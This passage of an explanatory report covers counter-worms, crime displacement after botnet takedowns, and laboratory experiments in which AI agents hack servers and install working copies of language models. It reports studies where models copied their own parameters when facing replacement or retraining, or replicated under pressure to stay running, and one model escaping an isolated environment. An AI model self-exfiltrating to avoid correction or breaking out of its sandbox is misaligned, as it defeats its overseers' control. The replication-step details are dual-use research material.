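- d*b*/d*t* = *β*ᵦ*b*(*s* + *a*)

Here *β*ₐ and *β*ᵦ are the speeds at which the two worms reach other computers. The malicious worm infects vulnerable computers, while the counter-worm takes over both vulnerable computers and those the malicious worm has infected. If the speeds are equal, the malicious worm keeps growing until copies of the counter-worm outnumber the computers still vulnerable.

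In this model, the counter-worm always displaces the malicious worm eventually, but it may arrive too late, since even a short infection can be enough to steal passwords or encrypt files. If both worms spread at the same speed and the malicious worm starts with *R* copies for each copy of the counter-worm, the equations imply that the malicious worm will infect a share of 1 − ln(1 + *R*)/*R* of all computers at some point. This share is 31 percent for a simultaneous start and 89 percent for a 30-to-1 lead. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy's own simulation, which included network delays, gave 35 percent for a simultaneous start.

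Doubling the counter-worm's speed cut the total in the simulation from 35 percent to 2 percent. But whoever writes a malicious worm can use the same techniques. In another test, a counter-worm that scanned twice as fast and concentrated on nearby addresses held the malicious worm to 2.2 percent of computers. When the malicious worm also favored nearby addresses, the counter-worm could not hold it below 80 percent.

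A faster counter-worm also generates more traffic. Both worms send their probes over the same connections, so a very aggressive counter-worm can slow itself down or knock out routers. A larger program has a similar effect. On the slowest connections tested, tripling the counter-worm's size made the average infection last about 50 percent longer. Weaver and Ellis note that a counter-worm released against Slammer at the outset would have disrupted the network as much as Slammer did, until the counter-worm stopped spreading.

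A counter-worm can clean an infected machine only if the first intruder has left a way in. Many attackers close the hole they used, and some worms block it by accident because the program they attack stops responding. On household devices, a restart often clears the infection, so the worms compete to infect the device again, and the one with more copies has the advantage. If 40,000 Hajime bots and 100,000 Mirai bots probed for the same devices at the same speed, Hajime would reach a restarted device first about 29 percent of the time.

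### The case against

Bontchev asked members of an online forum about viruses why they disliked the idea of a beneficial virus, and sorted their answers into twelve objections. The most serious technical objection is that a programmer cannot test a self-spreading program on every system it will reach, and has no easy way to recall the copies if a bug turns up later. Welchia's scanner is a good example of this problem.

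Asking permission first does not solve the problem. Bontchev imagines a hospital computer that stops to ask whether a virus may infect a program when it urgently needs to act. Even harmless changes can cause trouble. He describes a lawyer with poor eyesight who caught a fairly mild virus. The maker of the software that enlarged his documents refused to help him until he had removed the virus and reinstalled the program.

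Weaver and Ellis note that breaking into other people's computers is a serious crime in most countries, whatever the purpose. A government could authorize a counter-worm at home, but it would still be breaking the law in any other country the worm spread to, and might provoke retaliation. The court-ordered removals of Qakbot and PlugX carried less of this risk because the removal programs did not spread by themselves. The security company ESET nevertheless proposed that governments check any malware they plan to use against the objections to "good" viruses.

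Criminals can also benefit from a counter-worm by copying its code, as they could with BrickerBot's, or by taking over its command channel. Wifatch's developers acknowledged that someone might steal their signing key, though they thought a bug that let anybody in was more likely.

*Benevolent Worms* (Schneier on Security, 2008) puts consent ahead of these practical problems. Patching is hard largely because it involves persuading people. A worm is attractive because it skips that step, which is exactly why Schneier considers it a terrible idea.

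### The case for, and versions with consent

Wifatch's developers answered that the devices were already being misused. They said they felt bad about using other people's equipment, but that preventing password theft, wasted electricity and service interruptions mattered more. They tried only well-known passwords, so the devices they entered were open to anyone. When asked whether owners should trust them, they said no and told owners to secure their devices.

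This argument has some force because an infected camera also harms people without their consent. But it justifies stopping the attacks more easily than changing or destroying the camera. Internet providers can stop these attacks by quarantining the customer, as in Çetin and colleagues' experiment.

BrickerBot's author also hoped that broken devices would force manufacturers to improve security. By the end, he feared that fewer botnet attacks might have made manufacturers complacent instead, according to *Deobfuscating BrickerBot* (2018).

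Some researchers have looked for less intrusive methods. Provos (2004), in *Disabling Worms With Honeypots*, proposed using decoy computers to immunize only the infected machines that contacted them. This avoids random scanning and self-spreading software, but still changes machines without their owners' permission. *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* suggests using active defenses inside a network owned by one company or government agency. Weaver and Ellis reply that an organization with that much control can simply install patches centrally. That is safer, and it can be faster because the patching system already has a record of where every computer is.

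Fred Cohen, an early researcher on viruses, proposed a program that would copy itself around a network to delete temporary files, but only on machines where the administrator had placed an invitation file. Bontchev objected that an attacker could easily alter such a program and that ordinary scheduled software did the same job. He would accept self-spreading software if the owner sent a signed invitation and the program proved its identity before installing itself. According to WeLiveSecurity, this strongly resembles automatic antivirus updates, which are now routine.

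Old household devices often have no such update system. *Hey, you, keep away from my device* (Cao, Guan and colleagues, 2017) presents a "white" Mirai that the manufacturer of such a device would run with the customer's agreement. The customer restarts the device at an arranged time, and the manufacturer immediately breaks in, installs the program and blocks the vulnerable ports. If the program stops reporting to the manufacturer's server, the server installs it again. This deals with consent and restarts, and the prototype kept Mirai out. But it requires cooperative customers and manufacturers willing to guard old products indefinitely, and Mirai spread largely because such customers and manufacturers were scarce.

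## Rival botnets that take over after a takedown

Criminal botnets compete with one another for devices, as Hajime and Mirai did for cameras and routers. A takedown removes one competitor, which can leave more machines and customers for the rest. Criminologists call it displacement when crime moves elsewhere after police stop it in one place.

After a takedown, operators may switch to different malware, customers who rented the botnet may find another supplier, and rival botnets may take over infected machines that are still vulnerable. Arresting an operator doesn't reduce customers' demand or fix the vulnerable machines, so police can succeed against one botnet and still leave about as much crime as before.

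### What happens with ordinary crime

Displacement is less common than people often assume. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes crimes harder to commit in a particular setting, for example with better locks or lighting. The 102 evaluations that allowed a check for displacement contained 574 separate checks.

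Guerette and Bowers saw signs of displacement in 26 percent of the checks. In 27 percent, they saw crime also fall in places or forms that the project had not targeted, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. This may happen because offenders don't know exactly where the extra risk ends.

Two reviewers examined each check but recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" either effect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes advice for police, therefore treats the percentages as a general guide. It adds that when displacement occurs, it is usually smaller than the original gain. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (2011), Bowers, Johnson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about police work concentrated in small areas and called displacement "far from inevitable."

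Displacement may be more common online than offline. A burglar who avoids one street has to get to know another, while the customer of a closed website may need only a search engine to find a replacement. A takedown can also make bots easier for rivals to take over, whereas protecting a house from one burglar doesn't make it easier for others to rob. Botnet operators usually try to keep rivals off their bots, and they can't do this after losing control.

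### Spam after McColo

In November 2008 two internet carriers cut off McColo, the Californian hosting company that several large spam botnets relied on. The resulting drop in spam lasted only about four months, according to Google's filtering service.

Srizbi, which had been the largest source of spam, never regained that position. Other botnets, including Cutwail and Rustock, sent much of the spam that replaced Srizbi's. Spam volume recovered partly because operators found new hosts and partly because competitors gained business, but the total volume doesn't show how much each contributed.

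### Attack-for-hire services

The best measurements of displacement come from studies of booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks for a few dollars a month, often to people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Some booters use botnets, but many bounce traffic off badly configured servers. They send a server a small request that appears to come from the victim, and the server sends the victim a much larger reply. Researchers can count these attacks by running decoy servers that booters mistake for badly configured ones.

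In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) analyzed weekly attack counts from such decoys between June 2016 and April 2019. They used the long-term trend and the time of year to estimate how many attacks to expect each week. Attacks were growing by about 1 percent a week, so a takedown could keep them below the expected number even after the weekly count had climbed back to its earlier level.

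In the model, each disruption adds a negative number to the logarithm of the expected attack count. For the FBI's action in December 2018, that number was −0.393, so attacks fell to *e*^(−0.393), or about 68 percent, of the level expected without it. The researchers found five significant falls.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
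| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of the Webstresser booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of a Mirai author, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domain names and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Multiplying the size of each fall in attacks by its duration gives a rough measure of the total effect. The FBI's action prevented the equivalent of 3.2 weeks of expected attacks, and the HackForums closure prevented 3.9. The forum was only a place where booters advertised and customers compared them, so making suppliers harder to find seems to have worked at least as well as closing them. The same calculation gives 3.2 weeks for the Mirai sentencing, but Collier and colleagues noted that other events at the time may have contributed to that fall.

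The researchers first looked for unusual falls in attacks and then matched them to events in the news, which makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for an effect. Differences between countries make their explanation more convincing. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell significantly in the United States, France, Germany and Poland, but not in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who led the operation.

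Customers moved to the remaining booters after the December 2018 action closed two of the three largest. The third ended up with about 60 percent of the recovering market. Smaller booters also gained customers, although a sudden influx could overwhelm them and stop their attacks from working. From March 2019, the booters' own attack counts kept rising while the decoys' counts stayed fairly flat. Collier and colleagues think booters were switching to botnets, whose attacks the decoys could not detect.

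Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues found in *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) that one seized booter was among the million most popular websites again within three days, under a new domain name. Someone had registered the name six months earlier and left it unused. The researchers' old account still worked on the new site, so the operator had evidently kept the customer records.

Britain's National Crime Agency tried to reduce demand instead. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it bought Google advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for booters that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British addresses stopped growing, while attacks on American ones grew faster than before. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the campaign ended. Few other studies of this market have such a good comparison group. Collier and colleagues think the advertisements mainly discouraged new customers,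 who would not yet have had a supplier to replace.

### Two waves of seizures

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied a larger campaign, which some of them had helped police prepare. On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains from 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains from 11 booters, including nine they had already targeted in December.

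| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks | 20–40% fewer, for up to six weeks | No clear effect |

After the first wave, replacement sites appeared quickly but received 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the originals. The number of attacks still recovered within about six weeks, so customers must have found other suppliers or other methods. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also visited at least one other, which suggests that many customers already knew where else to go. A few customers apparently didn't notice the seizures, because automated requests for attacks kept arriving at the seized sites for months.

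The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves. Unlike the survivor in 2018, they did not take over the lost business. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery to smaller booters, none of which gained a large share of the market.

The first wave also had some effect beyond its targets. A popular directory of booters closed voluntarily, and people on HackForums became more worried about arrest. Britain's National Crime Agency added to the uncertainty by running fake booters that warned anyone who registered. These sites attracted about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest mostly faded after a week.

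Even six weeks may overstate the takedown's effect, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Vu and colleagues checked four sources of attack data and treat the fall as an upper limit on the seizures' effect. They also say attacks took about six weeks to recover after the 2018 action, although Collier and colleagues had estimated ten. Such estimates depend on how researchers model the normal level of attacks.

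### The succession of loaders

The loader market has fewer suppliers than the booter market, and its customers include ransomware gangs that can earn millions from one victim. After police took over Emotet in January 2021, the security company Check Point ranked TrickBot as the most widespread malware in February and IcedID as the second most widespread in March. Emotet had installed both programs on victims' computers, so their operators now needed other ways to reach victims. They could also sell Emotet's former customers access to infected computers.

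TrickBot's rise to the top of the ranking shows that ransomware gangs still had established alternatives, such as TrickBot and Qakbot. Total infections may still have fallen, because a ranking has a top entry however many infections there are.

The evidence that customers moved is better for the Qakbot takedown of August 2023. In September the email-security company Cofense began to see a large campaign that spread a loader called DarkGate, and the senders soon added a second loader, Pikabot. They used methods seen in earlier Qakbot campaigns, including replies to stolen email conversations and links that worked only for selected visitors. Proofpoint, another email-security company, also saw a criminal group it calls TA577, which had distributed Qakbot, start distributing Pikabot.

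The takedown probably sped up DarkGate's growth without being its only cause. Its developer began advertising it to a limited number of customers in June, more than two months before the FBI acted.

Operators sometimes have a replacement ready before they need one. IcedID's developers probably wrote Latrodectus, a loader that appeared in November 2023. TA577 and others had already tried it by the time police attacked IcedID and Pikabot in May 2024. A year later, Operation Endgame targeted Latrodectus too.

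### Lumma and StealC

Programs that steal passwords are even easier for customers to replace, because customers usually spread the malware themselves and need the developer only for the software and a control panel. Lumma was one of the most popular of these programs in early 2025. Microsoft identified more than 394,000 Windows computers infected with it between March 16 and May 16. In May, Microsoft used a court order to seize or block about 2,300 domain names, while the U.S. Department of Justice seized domain names that customers used to reach their control panels.

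Lumma's operators remained free and quickly set up new servers. Trend Micro found that the number of accounts Lumma targeted returned to near its usual level in June and July.

Lumma lost more business that autumn, after someone published the names and personal details of five people who allegedly ran it. They also lost control of their Telegram accounts, which made it hard for customers to know whom they were dealing with. Trend Micro saw customers move to two competitors, Vidar and StealC, though Lumma's activity began to rise again in late October. The exposure seems to have hurt Lumma more than losing its domain names did, but the earlier takedown may have made customers quicker to leave.

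StealC became a police target in turn. Otto reports that it could also install other malware, so some customers could use it instead of a separate loader. It is too early to know where StealC's customers will go after the server seizures of June and November 2026.

### Did Aisuru inherit Rapper Bot's devices?

Rapper Bot was a botnet of household devices that its alleged operator rented out for denial-of-service attacks. On August 6, 2025, American investigators searched his home in Oregon and took control of the botnet, which stopped its attacks. Prosecutors estimated that it had between 65,000 and 95,000 devices, according to CBS News.

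McMillan (2025), in *The FBI Destroyed an Internet Weapon, but Criminals Picked Up the Pieces*, reported a month later that Aisuru's operators had captured more than a quarter of the freed devices. Damian Menscher, the Google engineer who made the estimate, said several botnets had rushed to take the devices.

This is plausible because Aisuru and Rapper Bot had already been fighting over the same devices. XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever?* describes how botnets look for signs of competing malware, such as a running program whose file is missing, and shut it down. Aisuru avoids this check by keeping its file, giving it an innocent-looking name and loading shared code, as ordinary programs do. When police shut down Rapper Bot, they removed one of Aisuru's competitors.

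Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the network-security company Netscout, told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the remaining botnets had divided up Rapper Bot's devices. He said that even after owners restarted and cleaned their devices, the devices were generally infected again within minutes. Laboratory tests of Mirai had found similarly fast reinfection for some devices.

The captured devices explain only a small part of Aisuru's growth, however. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* reports Black Lotus Labs' finding that Aisuru grew from about 50,000 active bots a day to 200,000 within weeks of the takedown. On Menscher's estimate, Aisuru captured a quarter of Rapper Bot's 95,000 devices, or about 24,000, which would account for about 16 percent of that increase. Even all 95,000 would account for less than two-thirds of it.

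XLab's figures suggest that the takedown explains even less of Aisuru's size. A leaked picture of Aisuru's control panel showed more than 300,000 bots in late April, over three months before police acted, and XLab reported about the same number in September. Many of them were Totolink routers. One of Aisuru's operators had broken into the manufacturer's update server in April, so routers that requested an update could receive the malware instead.

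XLab and Black Lotus Labs probably counted different things, and XLab relied partly on an anonymous source and on leaks from Aisuru's enemies. But the size of the attacks also suggests that Aisuru was already powerful. KrebsOnSecurity reports that Aisuru launched an attack of more than 11 terabits per second in May. The record attack on September 1, which followed the capture of Rapper Bot's devices, reached 11.5 terabits per second.

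Aisuru's operators made their largest gains elsewhere, with a second botnet, Kimwolf, which grew to 800,000 bots by mid-October. According to The Hacker News (2026), nearly all the new bots were for sale on one residential proxy service, through which Kimwolf reached devices behind home routers. In CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet’s swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers*, Chris Formosa of Black Lotus Labs says that the Rapper Bot seizure helped both Aisuru and Kimwolf reach full strength, but that no other botnet had been able to reach Kimwolf's devices. If so, Rapper Bot had not been keeping Kimwolf off those devices, and most of Kimwolf's growth did not come from replacing Rapper Bot.

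In March 2026 the authorities acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller competitors at the same time, which left fewer established rivals to take over their bots. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* describes the operators' attempts to recover and a new tactic, in which bots searched local networks for Android devices with an open debugging connection.

### When the gap fills quickly

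Competitors can replace a botnet within days of a takedown when customers still want the service, the software is cheap or free, and vulnerable machines are already within reach. All three conditions held when police took down Rapper Bot. Anyone could build on Mirai's published code, and other botnets were already scanning for the same devices. A returning booter needed even less, often just a new domain name and a message to its customers.

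Rebuilding a specialized service takes longer. A new loader has to get past antivirus software, and ransomware gangs need to trust its seller. DarkGate could partly replace Qakbot within weeks because it already existed, but a new supplier would presumably need more time. Small booters also could not immediately handle all the customers of a larger one that had been taken down.

Defenders can slow the process further by reducing demand or by making machines unavailable to every botnet. The British advertisements appear to have kept demand down for about seven or eight months. Deutsche Telekom made machines unavailable by updating its customers' routers, which closed the security hole to every botnet that relied on it.

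Criminals can also move between hosting companies and registrars without fully replacing what they lose. Spamhaus observed in late 2025 that as some networks became stricter, abuse became more concentrated on those that did not. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) counted 14,952 command servers in the first half of 2026, 30 percent fewer than in the previous six months. Abuse of .cn domains rose almost ninefold during this period, while the registrar REG.RU reduced abuse by 90 percent. This resembles the partial displacement that criminologists often find, although fewer servers do not necessarily mean fewer infected machines or victims.

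In most of these cases, researchers cannot follow the same people and machines from one botnet to the next. A customer who appears to switch may have used both suppliers all along, and a new competitor may belong to the old operator. Devices are also hard to follow because their internet addresses change. Aisuru and DarkGate were already growing before their rivals went down, and without a comparison group, researchers cannot reliably tell how large they would have become anyway.

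## What experiments show about self-replicating AI agents

Conficker and Mozi kept spreading without their authors, but neither could find a new way into a machine. A worm that carried its own AI model might find one. An AI agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness, that lets it run commands on a computer and read the results. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether such agents can set up working copies of themselves on other machines without human help.

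### What an agent has to do

To make a copy that can make further copies, an agent has to complete four steps:

1. Find another machine and reach it over a network.
2. Gain the right to run programs there, by breaking in or by using access that someone has provided.
3. Install the model and the harness and get both working.
4. Start the copy with instructions that let it repeat the process.

The third step was fairly easy for older worms such as Mirai, whose program was small enough to run in a camera's memory. A capable language model can take up more than a hundred gigabytes and usually needs graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that data centers use to run AI. The experiments differ mainly in how many of these steps the researchers completed for the agent beforehand.

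### Tests that provided access in advance

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), from Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that two AI systems had copied themselves without human help. The title overstates the result, because the systems already had access to the computer and making a copy took roughly 30 steps of ordinary programming work.

Xudong Pan's group at Fudan later tested more models. In one study, 11 of 32 models copied themselves after receiving prompts like "prevent yourself from being killed," according to WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). One of the group's agents used Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It succeeded in 70 percent of attempts, but the researchers had again given it direct access to the target machine.

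RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying a model out of its developer's systems, setting it up on new machines, and staying on those machines. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. RepliBench did not test whether an agent could do all the tasks in order, and an agent that can do each one separately may still fail at that.

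The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their ability to self-replicate for longer than most. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that its measure of success at self-replication rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. Over roughly the same period, AI companies gave this ability less weight in their safety rules. OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it, and in 2026 Anthropic removed it from the list of abilities that trigger one of its stricter levels of protection.

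### Palisade Research's tests of hacking and copying

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026), researchers at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, also made their agents break into the target. In most runs, an agent started on one simulated machine, and a second machine ran a web application with a single security flaw. The prompt named the target and told the agent to break in and install a copy of the model. It contained no attack code, so the agent had to find the flaw, decide how to use it and work out how to move the files.

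The researchers counted a run as successful if the new copy answered questions, even if it did not attack another machine. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. The number in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model directing the attack | Model it copied | Runs | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 9 (19%) |
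| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 (33%) |

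The Claude and GPT models run only on servers their developers control, so they had no access to their own parameters and copied a Qwen model instead. The 81 percent for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it could install somebody else's model on a hacked machine. Only the Qwen agents replicated themselves. The best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, is small enough to run on a single data-center GPU that costs one or two dollars an hour to rent.

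Breaking into a target was usually easier than installing the model on it. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6 did no better at breaking in, so almost all of its improvement came in the installation. The open-weight agents that failed after breaking in usually did so because file transfers timed out or the task became too long for the model's context window. A better harness could prevent some of these failures, and the researchers had not tuned theirs.

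Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. If refusals count as failures, their success rates drop to 7 and 15 percent. But the refusals depended partly on how the researchers described the task, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

### A chain across four machines

The researchers also tested whether the copies could attack new targets. They took working copies that Qwen3.5-122B had installed and directed each one at a target with a different flaw. These copies produced another working copy in 9 percent of runs, and the next generation did so in 6 percent. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that copies become less capable, because the targets also changed.

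In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues rented four servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian server and did not intervene again. The agent broke into the American server, copied its own model, harness and prompt there, and started the copy, which did the same to the Finnish server. The copy in Finland then took over the Indian server. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the test.

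The one successful chain proved that a chain is possible, but we can't estimate from it how often others would fail. In simulated tests where each agent had to launch its own successor, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

A low success rate would not by itself stop such a worm, because a copy can try again. If each attempt takes an hour and one in three succeeds, the number of copies grows by a third every hour and doubles in about 2.4 hours, nearly twice as long as Mirai's average doubling time over its first 20 hours. This calculation assumes an endless supply of suitable targets, and the availability of such targets is where the test conditions most favored replication.

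Each target had one simple flaw and none of the usual defenses, such as a web application firewall or intrusion detection software. Each target also stored login details for the whole server where someone who broke into the web application could find them, which real applications rarely do. The agents already had their targets' names. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to search the internet for vulnerable servers with a powerful enough GPU. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild.

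Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about AI getting out of control than about criminals using agents to automate hacking methods they already know. Their emphasis seems right for the near future, though the same criminals could also release a worm.

### The Toronto worm

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm on a more realistic network in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smaller connected devices, and gave them weaknesses that are common in company networks. The worm was driven by one open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU. They ran the experiment 15 times, each time leaving the worm alone for seven days.

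In an average run, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8 percent of the network. The longest line of descent in a run averaged about five generations and reached seven at most. Assuming the worm started on one machine, the number of infected machines doubled about every 38 hours on average over the week. The network had only 33 machines, so the worm may have spread faster at first and slowed as it ran short of easy targets.

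Most of those machines could not have run the model. When the worm took over a machine with a GPU, it installed the model there. On other machines it installed only the harness, which sent prompts to a GPU machine and carried out the responses. A machine without a GPU could therefore still help the worm reach new targets, and the worm did not depend on any one GPU machine.

This design gets around the shortage of suitable targets that limited Palisade's agents, because only some of the victims need a GPU. The worm still needs at least one GPU, though, and a real home or small office may not have any.

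The worm was also more adaptable than the older ones. WannaCry could enter only computers with one particular flaw, whereas the Toronto worm worked out a separate attack for each machine and could try something else when an attack failed. By reading published security warnings, it also exploited three flaws that had become public after its model's training ended. These were known flaws that a patch or a change of settings could address, so the experiment did not show that the worm could discover new ones.

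Earlier researchers had mostly dismissed models this small as too weak for the job. Guan and colleagues think the models could already make good enough decisions and mainly lacked technical knowledge, which the team's harness supplied when needed. The harness also split each attack into stages and recorded what the agent had found, because small models tend to repeat failed attempts and lose track of passwords. The team withheld the harness's details to make the work harder to copy, so for now outsiders can't easily check how much of the result depended on it.

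The researchers put the weaknesses in the network themselves, so the 61.8 percent figure is not an estimate of how much of an ordinary company's network the worm would reach. But they also deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide. Page (2026) notes in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that not all experts saw a reason to panic.

### Anthropic's television boxes

The Palisade and Toronto agents needed GPUs, which most household devices don't have. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines whether agents could self-replicate using cheap devices instead. Zhou and Freeman work at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

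They bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes, similar to those in the Kimwolf botnet, for about $55 each. Each box had four gigabytes of memory, too little to run the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 they had chosen. They split the model across all 15 boxes on one local network, and it ran at 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. At that speed, 1,000 tokens take about 43 minutes.

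The researchers set up the boxes themselves, so this test showed only that such hardware can run a model. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of the research, reports their estimate for a botnet of Kimwolf's size. Two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies at once and produce a total of 80,000 tokens per second, about as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-center GPUs. At the measured speed, the total would be closer to 52,000 tokens per second. Either figure is probably optimistic, because few homes have 15 boxes and most groups would have to work over slower internet connections.

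Another experiment tested the installation step by having one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, get another, Llama 3.1 8B, running on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen succeeded on eight of nine types of machine, which included a Mac and a small computer for robotics projects. This ability would be useful to a worm because ordinary malware needs a version prepared in advance for each type of machine.

Small models also did better when a new agent could start with its predecessor's record of what had gone wrong in a failed installation. The success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 percent in later ones, without any retraining. Letting a small model ask the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 for advice did not help, because the small model didn't ask useful questions.

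### The missing model

Zhou and Freeman then tested the whole process on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. They put a worm on one machine and told it to spread to the rest. With GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other.

GLM-5.2 was installing copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model that can't do what GLM-5.2 did. Models of up to 30 billion parameters, about the size that a group of television boxes can run, completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. A worm that runs entirely on such devices needs a model small enough to run on them and capable enough to complete the whole process, and the experiments did not produce one.

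Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think a replicator built on one might then double in number every few days. This is plausible because the hardware is slow. If an agent had to produce 50,000 tokens to set up one copy, for example, 15 boxes would need about a day and a half to generate them. If the worm doubled every three days, it would take 48 days to grow from one copy to 64,500, the number of devices Mirai infected in 20 hours.

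Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, said the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). His reasons were that the researchers' own software started the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and anyone could access the target machines without a password.

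Kurtzer is right that the experiment did not show an AI escaping onto people's televisions. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that Zhou and Freeman themselves treat the results as an upper limit because of the missing password. But that condition isn't entirely artificial, since the test machines had an open Android debugging connection, the same weakness that Kimwolf used to infect television boxes on home networks. The stronger reason for doubt is the gap between the model that succeeded and the models that would fit on a television box.

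Saxton gives a small example of that gap. He ran a one-billion-parameter model on a household computer with as much memory as one of the television boxes, and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. It was much weaker than the models Anthropic tested, but closer to what a single cheap device can hold.

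### Capability and inclination

The agents in the 2026 tests spread because people had told them to, so the tests measured whether an agent can replicate if it tries. There is less evidence on whether an agent would try without being told.

Models have sometimes tried to copy themselves when researchers gave them a reason. Air and colleagues summarize several such cases:

- Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their parameters to another server after learning that someone planned to replace them.
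- Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents which indicated that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its parameters in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control group.
- Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a cluster of computers and put them under pressure to keep a service running. More than half of the models attempted to replicate.

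The Fudan prompt about not being killed belongs with these because it set a goal and left the model to choose copying as a way to reach it.

The UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests, even as success at the task rose to 60 percent. This is reassuring up to a point, but an agent that tries only in unusual circumstances could behave normally in every test that leaves those circumstances out. Air and colleagues also expect the tendency to self-replicate to grow as developers train models for longer tasks, since an agent is more likely to finish a long task if nobody shuts it down. Tests so far neither confirm this prediction nor rule it out.

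If a person releases the worm on purpose, the model's own inclination to replicate hardly matters. The person supplies the goal, as the researchers did, and can pick an open-weight model that doesn't refuse.

### Has it happened outside a test?

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported an AI agent spreading its own model from machine to machine outside a controlled test. Zhou and Freeman wrote in October, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Air and colleagues mention one incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found real security flaws and escaped its isolated environment, but it did not copy itself.

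## Differences that would make AI agents harder to eradicate than botnets

Nobody has yet had to take down a population of self-replicating AI agents, so a comparison with botnets must rely on laboratory tests and argument. Defenders have fought botnets by cutting off and arresting operators, taking over command channels and closing security holes. All of these methods would probably work less well against agents, though some of the differences are smaller than they first appear.

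### Copies that carry on without orders

Most bots do little after they lose contact with their operator, because they need someone to tell them which website to flood or which program to install. An AI agent might not need further orders. In Palisade's chain of four servers, each agent gave its copy the original prompt along with the model and harness. Air and colleagues note that a finished copy ran entirely on its new machine. Cutting it off from the person who started the chain would therefore not have stopped it.

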